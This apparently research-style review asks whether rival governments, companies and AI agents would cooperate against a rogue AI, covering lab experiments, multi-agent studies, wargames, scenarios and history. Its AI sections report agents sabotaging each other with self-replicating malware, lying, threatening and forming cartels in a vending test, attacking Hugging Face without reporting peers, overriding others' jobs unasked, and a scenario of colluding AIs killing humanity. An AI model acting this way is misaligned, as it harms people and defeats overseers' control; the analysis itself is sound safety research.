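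The description of a threat also affects how much people cooperate. In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation* (Barclay and Benard, 2020), 120 people played in groups of three for 20 rounds. In each round, players chose how much money to keep and how much to put into a fund. The fund paid everyone back and lowered the risk that the whole group would earn nothing. Half of the groups read that their firm might lose out to rival firms, and the other half read that it might run out of money to operate. The incentives were identical, and fewer than 6% of the words in the instructions differed, but people contributed more when they read about rivals, especially if the risk was low.

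People may cooperate more readily against a rogue AI if they see it as an enemy rather than a malfunction, as balance-of-threat theory would suggest. But Barclay and Benard measured cooperation only within groups, so the increase might not extend to cooperation between rivals.

Players could also pay to change the risk that others saw, without changing the real one. They spent money to exaggerate the risk under both descriptions, and the highest-ranked players exaggerated the threat from rivals more than lower-ranked players did. The earlier theory of relative gains suggested that a trailing developer would overstate the danger to learn from the leader. This experiment suggests that leaders have reasons of their own to overstate the danger, so it is sensible to discount warnings from either.

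A common enemy can even make rivals less willing to listen to each other. Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, recruited 1,670 American Republicans and Democrats. Some read about Russia, Iran and China conspiring against the United States, while others read about Fourth of July celebrations or ancient drawings. Each then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had been to college and saw a very different estimate from a bot labelled as a supporter of the other party. Participants could then revise their first answer, and were paid more for accuracy.

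Republicans who had read about the common enemy moved less towards the supposed Democrat's estimate than Republicans who had read about the drawings. Democrats showed no significant difference. An American strike killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani halfway through the study, and Republicans who took part afterwards were even less open to the estimate. Jahani and colleagues think the article made Republicans feel more American without making them see Democrats as fellow Americans. Reading an article is very different from facing an attack, but the players were deciding whether to believe a rival's information, much as a security team would have to if a competitor sent it a list of infected servers.

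The evidence on whether such effects last comes mostly from real wars. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* reviews several studies of people who lived through them. Older Israelis were more willing to punish unfair behaviour in a bargaining game during the conflict with Hezbollah than before or after it. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, people who had lived through war when they were roughly 7 to 20 years old showed a lasting increase in fairness towards their own group, but not towards outsiders. If a rogue AI had similar effects, unity within each side might outlast the emergency, but any goodwill between rivals might not.

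### One agent each

Researchers have tested language models on many of the classic games. GovSim tests whether AI agents can share a resource without exhausting it, and CoopEval tests which mechanisms keep them cooperating in social dilemmas. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) points out that such tests score payoffs in a game and don't imitate a workplace in which several agents each act for a different person.

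*Worse Together* does imitate one. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers sharing a budget of AI tokens, programmers sharing a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends sharing a food order or a booking. In each, the users can't all get everything they ask for, but sensible compromises exist. Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent serving all the users with a team of agents that each served one user and could send messages to one another. They normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba.

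| Setting and model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Token budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code merging, Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Code merging, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% |

The first four rows give the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible. The clinic rows give the share of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient they displaced. These rows cover the harder cases, where information about a patient was spread over several calls. When a single call contained all the information, the gap nearly closed for some models, including GPT-5.6-sol.

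If a rogue AI left traces with several companies, each would also have only part of the evidence, so the harder clinic cases are more relevant. But bringing the facts together wasn't always enough. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed an urgent patient, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. Agents often booked the patient for a later day to avoid displacing a routine appointment. Companies that pool their logs could fail in the same way if they all know about the intruder but none is willing to interrupt a customer's service.

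Larger teams did worse at sharing the token budget. A smaller share of the agents ever acted, too. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share was 82% in the small teams and 25% in the large ones. This drop resembles the volunteer's dilemma, although the inactive agents here had their own users' jobs to run. The scenarios also differed between team sizes, so size may not be the only cause.

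On average, OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that overrides others can sometimes get a better result for the group, but no company is likely to accept that from a competitor's AI.

Agents often read messages too late to act on them. In the food orders and bookings, one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The request reached the agent that placed the final order in at least 94% of team runs, but that agent read it before committing in only 47–67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns,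 against 46% without the rule. Rivals could adopt a similar rule without trusting each other much. For example, they could block their agents from shutting down a shared service until the agents had read any warnings from other companies.

In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81% against 70%), perhaps because they still shared a calendar and patient notes. Similarly, a well-kept shared record of a rogue AI's known addresses may be more useful than thousands of agents messaging each other at once.

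These users were much friendlier to each other than competing AI developers are. They had different priorities but didn't want each other to fail, and explaining what they needed revealed nothing valuable. Hostility and trade secrets seem unlikely to make coordination easier. Paliskara and colleagues also reported results separately for each model, so the experiments don't show how well agents from rival developers would work together.

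### Who looks after the whole

Coordination can break down even when agents share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Anthropic models, comparing single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code. In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

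The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone averages more than $1,000 per patient across the whole group. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1.

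Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each agent finished its own piece, and often nobody checked whether the assembled program was safe. An agent that noticed a problem was less likely to fix it than a lone agent would have been, because the problem lay in another agent's part of the code. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The gap fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

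This statistical explanation doesn't prove that those behaviours caused the gap. It was also weaker in the other main task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation without losing readers. On that task, Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points less safe than its single agent, and diffusion of responsibility clearly explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. So a developer can't predict how badly a team of its agents will do on one task from how it did on another, let alone from how a single agent behaves.

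Neither asking agents to review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. Naming one of the coders as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. A written safety specification alone added 15 points, apparently by making agents more cautious, and the two together added 32. Similarly, Paliskara and colleagues found that every version of a team lead improved the results with the token budget.

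Rivals would find the specification easier to adopt than the lead. The lead worked because every agent belonged to the same team and accepted the lead's authority over all the code. Competing companies could agree on who must raise an alarm, but they would find it harder to accept a safety lead with permission to change anything in a competitor's data centre. Paliskara and colleagues found a partial alternative in the code-merging task, where Opus 5's agents did about as well without a lead as with one, as long as all of them knew the release manager's order of priorities. If rivals could agree beforehand which services to shut down first, they might need much less central command.

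Similarity between agents can also hinder coordination. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a test in which groups of nine agents could complete all eight jobs only if at least six agents asked for resource A and at least two for resource B. When each agent in a group saw a different random number, the overall demand for A hardly changed, but choices within groups became more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups completed every job. Rival defenders that use copies of one popular model might similarly all search the same place for a rogue AI. Having several developers could help, because their systems are less likely to make the same choices.

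### Agents with opposing orders

AI agents given incompatible instructions can come into open conflict, even when they are copies of one model. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several Claude agents to convert the same codebase into different programming languages. The agents tried to stop each other's work and shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

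Nobody had told these agents that the others were enemies. If a disagreement about programming languages can escalate that far, agents serving governments hostile to each other could do worse, even if each sincerely tried to protect its own network.

Training AI agents to resist hostile agents may make them worse at cooperating with honest ones. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to make the model resistant to adversarial agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8. A defender does need to resist a rogue AI's manipulation, but one that has learned to treat every unfamiliar agent as an opponent may be a poor partner for a competitor's honest agent. The cartels suggest that rival agents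 can cooperate when they profit from it, including at the public's expense.

There is little direct evidence on whether one AI system would report another's misconduct. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, some justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing it, and Anderson found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. That is a bad sign, but it is weak evidence about well-behaved systems, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for those tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. An agent was also unlikely to find the others' hidden message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

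The agents also came from one developer. Anderson argues that copies of a model are likely to fail together, so a monitor should ideally come from a different model family. A competitor's system would fit, but nobody knows whether it would report what it saw, or to whom, if its owner preferred to keep the information private.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested how agents that serve rivals respond to a rogue third party. Of the nearest experiments, *Worse Together* has separate users but no attacker, and the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* face a safety problem but share a single goal. A closer test could give each agent a principal that wants to stay ahead of the others, then release another agent into their shared systems with stolen passwords and orders to spread. Researchers could measure how soon the defenders warned each other and whether they withheld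 anything.

Such a study would be expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once, with a team of Opus 5 agents, takes about 3.4 billion tokens. The study would also need a capable attacker, because such an attacker would choose its targets, which a shortage of tokens or water can't do. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2014) shows why this matters in a theoretical model. If defenders must visibly commit to their defences first, an intelligent attacker can go after whoever is exposed, which makes joint defence either more or less likely, depending on the costs and benefits.

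The stakes are harder to reproduce. Milinski's students could lose at most €40, and the AI agents had nothing of their own to lose. Larger stakes might well increase cooperation, since the students cooperated more when failure was more likely to cost them their money. But a company with billions of dollars at stake also has far more to lose from sharing its secrets, and no laboratory has tested the two effects together.

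Experiments also need principals who stay involved. In the token-budget scenarios, each user gave an agent one opening message and then left it to work. A chief executive or a minister would keep interrupting, and might cancel a promise the agent had made an hour earlier. After one or two such cancellations, a rival's agent would have good reason to wait for a human signature before sharing anything.

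## Wargames and scenarios of a rogue AI crisis

Experiments with students and AI agents leave out the people who would make the biggest decisions in a crisis. In wargames, some of those people, or their former colleagues, respond to a fictional emergency.

Most wargames about AI are *tabletop exercises*, in which players talk through a situation without moving troops or touching real networks. Each player takes a role, such as defence secretary or head of an AI company. A facilitator describes the situation, the players say what they would do, and the facilitator then introduces an *inject*, a piece of news that changes the problem, such as a blackout or a rival's announcement. In some games the facilitator also decides, often by rolling dice, whether an action succeeds. In others nobody judges the actions, and the game produces only a discussion.

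A single wargame can reveal a missing legal power, for example if one player orders every cloud company to switch off a suspect model and nobody knows which law allows this. A game can also show how people misread a signal, or produce an option that no planner had considered. It is a much weaker guide to what governments would probably do, because another group of players might choose differently.

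### RAND's robot insurgency

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series called Infinite Potential about crises that advanced AI might cause. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since reported running hundreds of simulations in total. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, a rogue AI causes the crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) reported on four runs of this scenario that they held over two months from spring 2025.

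The players formed a mock Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and each run took about two hours. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the 12 players in the third run was an official, but all 11 in the fourth were.

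In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

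In every run, the players tried in the first turn to work out who was behind the attack, because each answer called for a different response. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China at once to lock down networks, which would be difficult if the United States was also mobilising against China.

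Calling Beijing makes sense under two of these three explanations, but even a modest chance that China is the attacker could stop officials from doing so. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperating with China brings a benefit of 10 if China is innocent and a loss of 40 if it is the attacker. Officials should then cooperate only if they put the chance that China is guilty below 20%. Few intelligence agencies could honestly put the chance that low in the first days of such an attack.

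The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. A government could take such steps, and tell a rival about them, before deciding whether the rival was guilty.

Once players in all four runs knew that a rogue AI was responsible, they said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They thought the government should set up a private line to Beijing before any such crisis. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the emergency. These aims can conflict, since China may mistake fleet movements meant to deter opportunists for preparations to attack.

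The players would also have called companies, because private laboratories employ much of the AI talent, network owners would hold the evidence, and robot manufacturers, some of them abroad, would have to help shut the robots down. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications that all these calls would use. In two runs, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since civilians might also destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. Ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer had found the nuclear version of these weapons unreliable.

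All four groups wanted to work with China, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only half of all possible groups wanted to, a random sample of four would still be unanimous in favour about 6% of the time. The runs also weren't independent, because the same team organised them and made small changes to the scenario as it went along. More importantly, nobody played China, so when the players wanted to call Beijing, no one could demand something in return or suspect a trick.

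The scenario also made attribution easier than it would likely be in a real crisis, since the players got a firm answer after one week. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about using public information to detect AI systems outside human control. They concluded that such methods are worth building but can't, on their own, detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might be able to attribute the attack quickly. A version in which players never get an answer would be at least as useful.

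### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Each turn represents two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and which AI research to fund, and it can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, using dice where the outcome is uncertain.

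*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete, which they found hard to achieve. Their chances were best when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time, and signed treaties with strict verification.

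In most games, however, teams split into national blocs. Players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company often planned their moves together at one table, although nobody had told them to. American companies generally sided with their government too, but deceived it more often. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and the victims often found out only near the end. Late in the race, American and Chinese leaders often negotiated, but under time pressure they usually failed to agree on terms. In a few games they agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, but at least one team usually cheated. Agreements also weakened when a US election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one, although how much depended on how the players portrayed the new president.

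In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues now consider it critical for rivals to agree beforehand that whoever loses the race will keep its independence. Such a guarantee would probably help joint defence too, because a government that expects its rival to dominate it once the rogue AI is gone has less reason to help destroy that AI. Companies and governments in the games did sometimes pool their cyber forces, but they did so against an attack they expected from the other bloc.

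The game usually ends at the point where a rogue AI emergency would begin. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe. Several teams often deploy on the last turn. Each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. The facilitator then describes the consequences, and the players never find out whether they could have fought the unsafe system together.

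Some of the results also come partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. They designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, which makes it unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator asks each of them in private whether it will comply or defect. Being asked may tempt some players to defect, and cheating has no consequences for them outside the game. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a description of the game by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, states that one purpose of the game is to make such AI and its risks feel more plausible. That is a reasonable aim for a teaching tool, but it could lead designers to prefer rules that produce frightening endings.

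The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the paper, and they filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players worked on AI or were training to do so, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. These players were probably more willing than most people to slow down for safety, so their failure to do so is stronger evidence than a random group's failure would be.

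### Who plays the rival

The players in Intelligence Rising were mostly from Europe and North America, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. They generally portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. They may be right, but their choices reflect Western beliefs and are weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

*Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in which members of two congressional committees played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The agent's training material covered Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Learning from so many hacking operations makes the agent a poor guide to when China would cooperate, though it may be a good opponent to practice against.

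*GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated the American restrictions on chip exports from 2022, with AI agents playing all 13 actors, including governments, chipmakers and AI labs. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which had members from both the American and Chinese sides. But the two countries' interests conflict directly over chips, and the designers had based each agent on its real counterpart's record and stated red lines, so the result mainly shows that the agents followed their assigned roles.

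Other exercises have involved real companies or several governments, but with human enemies. In May 2026, executives from 14 technology companies joined US Cyber Command in an army exercise set in 2027 (Breaking Defense, 2026). In the scenario, an adversary used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the army's defences. Some of these companies may be fierce competitors, but in the exercise they were all on the same side of a conflict between states.

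*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. To act against the company, the government had to admit a failure and damage a national asset. It also had to rely on the company's own account of how dangerous the model was. In the second turn, an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared, and the government's influence over the first developer was no longer useful. The players had to consider whether to share threat intelligence (information about attackers and their tools) only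 with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries.

No published exercise appears to have put American and Chinese players, or competing developers playing themselves, against a rogue AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes unofficial talks in which experts from both countries have continued to discuss loss of control and other AI risks. These experts would be suitable players for such an exercise. The two sides could sit in separate rooms with different evidence and a telephone line between them, and each could decide how much to tell the other.

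### Scenarios on paper

A written scenario is an argument told as a story. It can show what a good or bad outcome would require, but it is not evidence of what people would do, because the writer makes every character's decisions.

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows an American and a Chinese developer to superintelligence. The two countries eventually agree to have their AI systems design a new one, Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. That purpose overrides any later orders or retraining, so neither government can go back on the treaty. Consensus-1 is the most ambitious version of the jointly built enforcer discussed earlier.

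In the scenario's hopeful ending, the American AI is aligned and the Chinese one isn't. In the other ending, neither is aligned, and the two systems use the deal to divide the future between themselves and then kill humanity. The treaty would look like a success to the governments in both cases. People would therefore need to know whether their AI systems were loyal before letting them design an enforcer that nobody could later correct.

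The *Rogue Replication* variant is closer to the question of joint defence, because escaped AIs spread while the two states are still competing. The American and Chinese AI systems, Safer-1 and DeepCent-1, advise their governments to design Consensus-1 together, and the world flourishes without the United States controlling it. This requires both systems to give honest advice and both governments to follow it. A minister might suspect the two systems of colluding because they recommended the same plan.

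The AI Futures Project also runs exercises based on its scenario. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in 30-minute rounds that each represented a few months. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would have better plans than a person pretending to be one. This makes the game too easy for the human side, unless the facilitator assumes that the AI's plans work, which could make it too hard.

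*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a player's account of a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027* in which the humans did cooperate. The AI went rogue openly, and the players carried out an international shutdown and unplugged the servers. But this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players concluded that it would probably win eventually. Their conclusion depends on how much an AI could do with so little computing power, which no exercise can settle. The delay is more plausible, since governments usually take a long time to reach agreements.

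### Where the games agree

Results from different designers' exercises are most consistent on timing. Shamir and colleagues report that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis in their exercises. The Intelligence Rising players ran out of time for treaties, the Washington players took months to shut everything down, and the players in Robot Insurgency wanted a communication line to Beijing in place before they needed it. All these games compress days or years into a few hours, so the exact delays are poor estimates of real ones. But the games differ in their rules, enemies and players, so a flaw in any one design can't explain the pattern.

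The games also suggest that officials would lose time deciding what kind of event they faced. The European players debated whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem. In *Responding to the Unknown*, an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), players first got ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, and later saw signs of foreign interference. RAND's scenario starts with a suspected foreign attack and moves to a rogue AI. The order could easily affect whom players blame, and a designer could measure this by running one scenario in both orders with similar groups. Nobody seems to have done so, or to have repeated another team's exercise to see whether the results hold.

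In both the American and the European exercises, the government depended on companies for information about the AI. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if the teams were independent, because RAND's American and European teams use the same method.

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted to cooperate with rivals, while those in Intelligence Rising mostly failed to. The games' designs could explain much of the difference. In Robot Insurgency, the players knew that a common enemy was attacking and had no rival to beat. In Intelligence Rising, the teams were competing to win and the danger was still hypothetical. Neither game covers the harder case in which an escaped AI is doing real damage and each rival still hopes to gain an advantage over the others. Intelligence Rising could test this case by having the teams play two more turns after someone deploys an unsafe AI.

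## History: rival powers facing a shared threat

Governments have had to decide whether to join forces with a rival when the wrong choice could mean losing their country, a risk that players in a wargame don't face. There are enough such cases to compare.

### Rising empires

Balance-of-power theory expects states to combine against the strongest, and most of the evidence for it comes from Europe in the last five centuries. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), test the theory on older and more distant cases.

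The book's eight studies cover the Middle East under Assyria (900–600 BCE), the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas between 1400 and 1800, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. A state counted as balancing only if it tried to check the power that might dominate everyone. Siding with that power against a local enemy didn't count, though states were often tempted to do it. In the 730s BCE, for example, the kingdom of Judah asked Assyria for protection against two of its neighbours. Assyria conquered both, and Judah became its vassal.

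Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome in their cases "over and over again" was hegemony, meaning that one state effectively controlled the foreign policy of others. They also looked for failed attempts at resistance, since states might have tried to balance and lost. According to a reader's blog summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), balancing played a role only about half of the time. That figure may describe how power was distributed rather than how often states resisted, because the book's last chapter counts the decades that systems spent with different numbers of leading powers. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and also found strong evidence against the idea that balance is the normal condition.

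The project didn't test balance-of-threat theory, so a king who ignored a distant empire to fight a dangerous neighbour counts as a failure here, although that theory might have predicted his choice. Even so, the explanations that Kaufman and colleagues set out to test could also apply to a rogue AI. Each state would rather leave the resistance to others. Early on, nobody can be sure which of several ambitious powers is the most dangerous, and weakening one may help another. The rising power can buy off some of its opponents. Influential people inside a threatened state resist reforms that would strengthen it, because those reforms hurt them.

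Ancient China shows most of these problems at once. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) describes how Chinese states stopped one would-be conqueror after another for more than three centuries. Then Qin, a fairly weak state in the west, began reforms in 356 BCE, and by 221 BCE it had conquered all six of its main rivals. Over that period, Qin started 51 wars involving great powers, and its opponents responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances. The other three beat it, but not badly enough to stop its rise. The six rivals also kept attacking each other, in 27 of the period's 95 great-power wars.

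For a long time, Qin's rivals had some excuse for not combining against it. Another state, Qi, was at least as strong until 288 BCE, and Qin encouraged the others to unite against Qi instead. Their coalition crushed Qi in 284 BCE. Qin was clearly the main threat only after that, and by then most of its rivals were too weak to stop it.

Qin also used lies and bribes to break up alliances. In 312 BCE, it offered the king of Chu 600 li (about 300 kilometres) of territory if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. He did, but Qin gave him only 6 li. In 247 BCE, after a general from the state of Wei led an allied army to victory over Qin, Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and Hui records no effective alliance after it. A rogue AI that could forge messages and read its opponents' mail could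 use the same tactics more easily.

Europe has a better record. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that over the last five centuries European states often formed coalitions against a power that threatened to dominate the continent. They were much less likely to combine against the leading sea power, and more likely to ally with it. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than other great powers' land.

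### Six shared threats

The shared threat in those studies was always another state, but rivals have also faced epidemics and criminals together. The table compares three wars with three threats of other kinds.

| Threat | When rivals recognised it | How long joint action took | Who bore the cost | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1792–1815 | By 1793 | Months for a first coalition, 20 years for one that held | Britain paid much of the money, and continental countries suffered most of the deaths | The victors nearly fought each other, then avoided a general war for decades |
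| Nazi Germany | Gradually, 1933–39 | Eight years from Hitler taking power, but three weeks from the invasion of the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people, and the United States sent supplies | Cold War within about two years |
| Japan's invasion of China | 1931 | Six years | Nationalist armies fought most of the large battles | Civil war, then Communist victory in 1949 |
| Smallpox | Long known, with a plan to eradicate it from 1958 | Nine years to an intensive campaign, ten more to the last natural case | Affected countries paid about two-thirds, and the superpowers gave vaccine, money and staff | Eradication, and a secret Soviet weapons programme |
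| Somali piracy | 2008 | Months | Navies and shipping companies | Attacks nearly stopped, and NATO and Russia stopped cooperating in 2014 |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 to January 2020 | China and the United States never organised a joint response | Nearly every country, with poorer ones waiting longest for vaccines | A dispute over the virus's origin, and an agreement in 2025 without the United States |

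The dates of recognition are debatable, especially for Germany, because some officials saw each danger years before their governments acted on it.

### France and the separate peace

France went to war with Austria and Prussia in 1792, and by the next year Britain had assembled a coalition of most of the major European states. Prussia and Spain made peace with France in 1795, and Austria followed in 1797. A second coalition lost Russia when the tsar changed his mind, and lost Austria after defeats in 1800. A third collapsed when Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz in December 1805. Prussia had stayed out of that war, but fought France the next year and lost at Jena. Russia made peace in 1807 after losing at Friedland. Austria fought France again in 1809 and lost. In 1812, Austria and Prussia sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia.

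Together, these states had more men and money than France, so historians and political scientists have argued about why they kept failing. Paul Schroeder, Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo maintain that many of them were hardly balancing against France at all, and instead tried to hide from it or profit by joining it. Whiteneck (2001) replies in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* that they usually left a coalition after a crushing defeat and came back when they could. Austria was at war with France for 13 of the 23 years and Russia for 13½, compared with 22 for Britain. Whiteneck's account fits Austria well but fits Prussia less well, because Prussia stayed neutral for more than ten years after 1795 while its neighbours fought.

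Whiteneck explains the states' choices with a simple game in which a continental state ranks its possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If France threatens the state and Britain isn't actively helping, joining a coalition ranks 1 and staying out ranks 2, so the state stays out. If Britain supplies money, ships and troops against the same threat, joining ranks 4 and staying out ranks 1, so the state joins. The rankings are Whiteneck's judgement, so the game illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. British subsidies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–1812, but the coalitions in the second period still lost.

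The coalition of 1813 had advantages the others lacked. Napoleon had lost most of his army in Russia, and the allies had learned from their defeats. They agreed to retreat from any army that Napoleon led in person and to attack his marshals instead. In March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make the kind of separate peace that had ruined the earlier coalitions.

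After Napoleon abdicated, the alliance against him nearly broke up. In January 1815, Austria and Britain signed a secret treaty with France, the country they had just defeated, against Prussia and Russia. Then Napoleon escaped from Elba. The news reached Vienna on March 7, and the four powers renewed their alliance 18 days later, on March 25. They had needed 20 years to form a lasting coalition before, but this time their leaders were already together in Vienna, they had a treaty to renew, and everyone knew what Napoleon could do.

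### Germany, Japan and the enemy next door

In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reasons to fear Germany, but the three never combined against it. France and the Soviet Union signed a pact in 1935 without agreeing on how their armies would work together. In 1938, Britain and France let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia at a conference that excluded the Soviet Union. The three governments held military talks in August 1939, but these stalled because Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory, even to fight Germany. Hitler offered Stalin a share of Poland and control of most of the Baltic states, which Britain and France could not offer. Stalin accepted, and for almost two years the Soviet Union supplied Germany with grain, oil and metals.

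In April 1941, Winston Churchill warned Stalin that German forces were gathering in the east. The evidence came from decoded German messages, but Churchill attributed it to a trusted agent to hide that Britain could read them. Stalin dismissed this warning and many others, including some from Soviet spies. He suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into its war. His suspicion was reasonable, since Britain did want the Soviet Union to fight Germany, but the warning was true. Hiding its source probably made it easier to dismiss.

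Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941. On July 12, Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to help each other and not to make peace with Germany separately. The invasion had ended Stalin's deal with Hitler, and Hitler was not offering another. Britain and the Soviet Union still did not trust each other, and Churchill had been one of Britain's fiercest anti-communists.

The alliance then held until Germany surrendered, despite surprisingly little trust and a very uneven burden. The Soviet army fought on its own front under its own commanders, and the United States sent trucks, food and aircraft. Britain passed on some intelligence from decoded messages but disguised the source. The Americans and British hid the atomic bomb project from Stalin, who learned about it from spies. When the Western allies put off landing in France until 1944, Stalin suspected them of letting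 Germany and the Soviet Union exhaust each other.

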